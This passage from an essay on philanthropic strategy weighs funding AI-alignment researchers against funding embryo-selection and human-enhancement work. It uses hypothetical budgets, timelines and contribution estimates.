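The donor could use the recruiting route to speed up the creating route. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* already appeals to biotechnology researchers, founders and investors. At $1 million a year each, $200 million of the laboratory budget would pay for twenty outstanding stem-cell biologists for ten years. If they made the stronger embryo methods available five years earlier, which is an assumption, enhanced people in the high case would start work in 2052 and contribute 8,000 units by 2060 instead of 3,000. The extra 5,000 is nearly as much as all 40 alignment recruits contribute. The biologists would also lose little by switching, because they would stay close to their own subject.

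Researchers recruited into alignment could also help the enhanced generation. They could write the textbooks, rule out approaches that fail and build institutes where newcomers would want to work. If that raised the share of enhanced people who choose alignment from 1% to 2%, it would double the enhanced generation's contribution to the field.

The routes compete most directly for money. In the high case, 40 recruits cost $800 million over twenty years, which leaves too little to fund both the laboratory work and the births. The routes also compete for a few people, such as Benson-Tilsen, who left alignment research to work on enhancement. The reputation of one route could also affect the other. A mathematician who would consider an AI safety institute might stay away if its main donor were better known for paying to select embryos for intelligence.

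However, the donor does not have to commit to everything in 2027. Recruits are paid year by year, and the $500 million for births would not be due until the laboratory work succeeded, in 2037 at the earliest. By then it will be clear whether Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts were right, and the first recruits will have had ten years to show whether living people can make progress on alignment.
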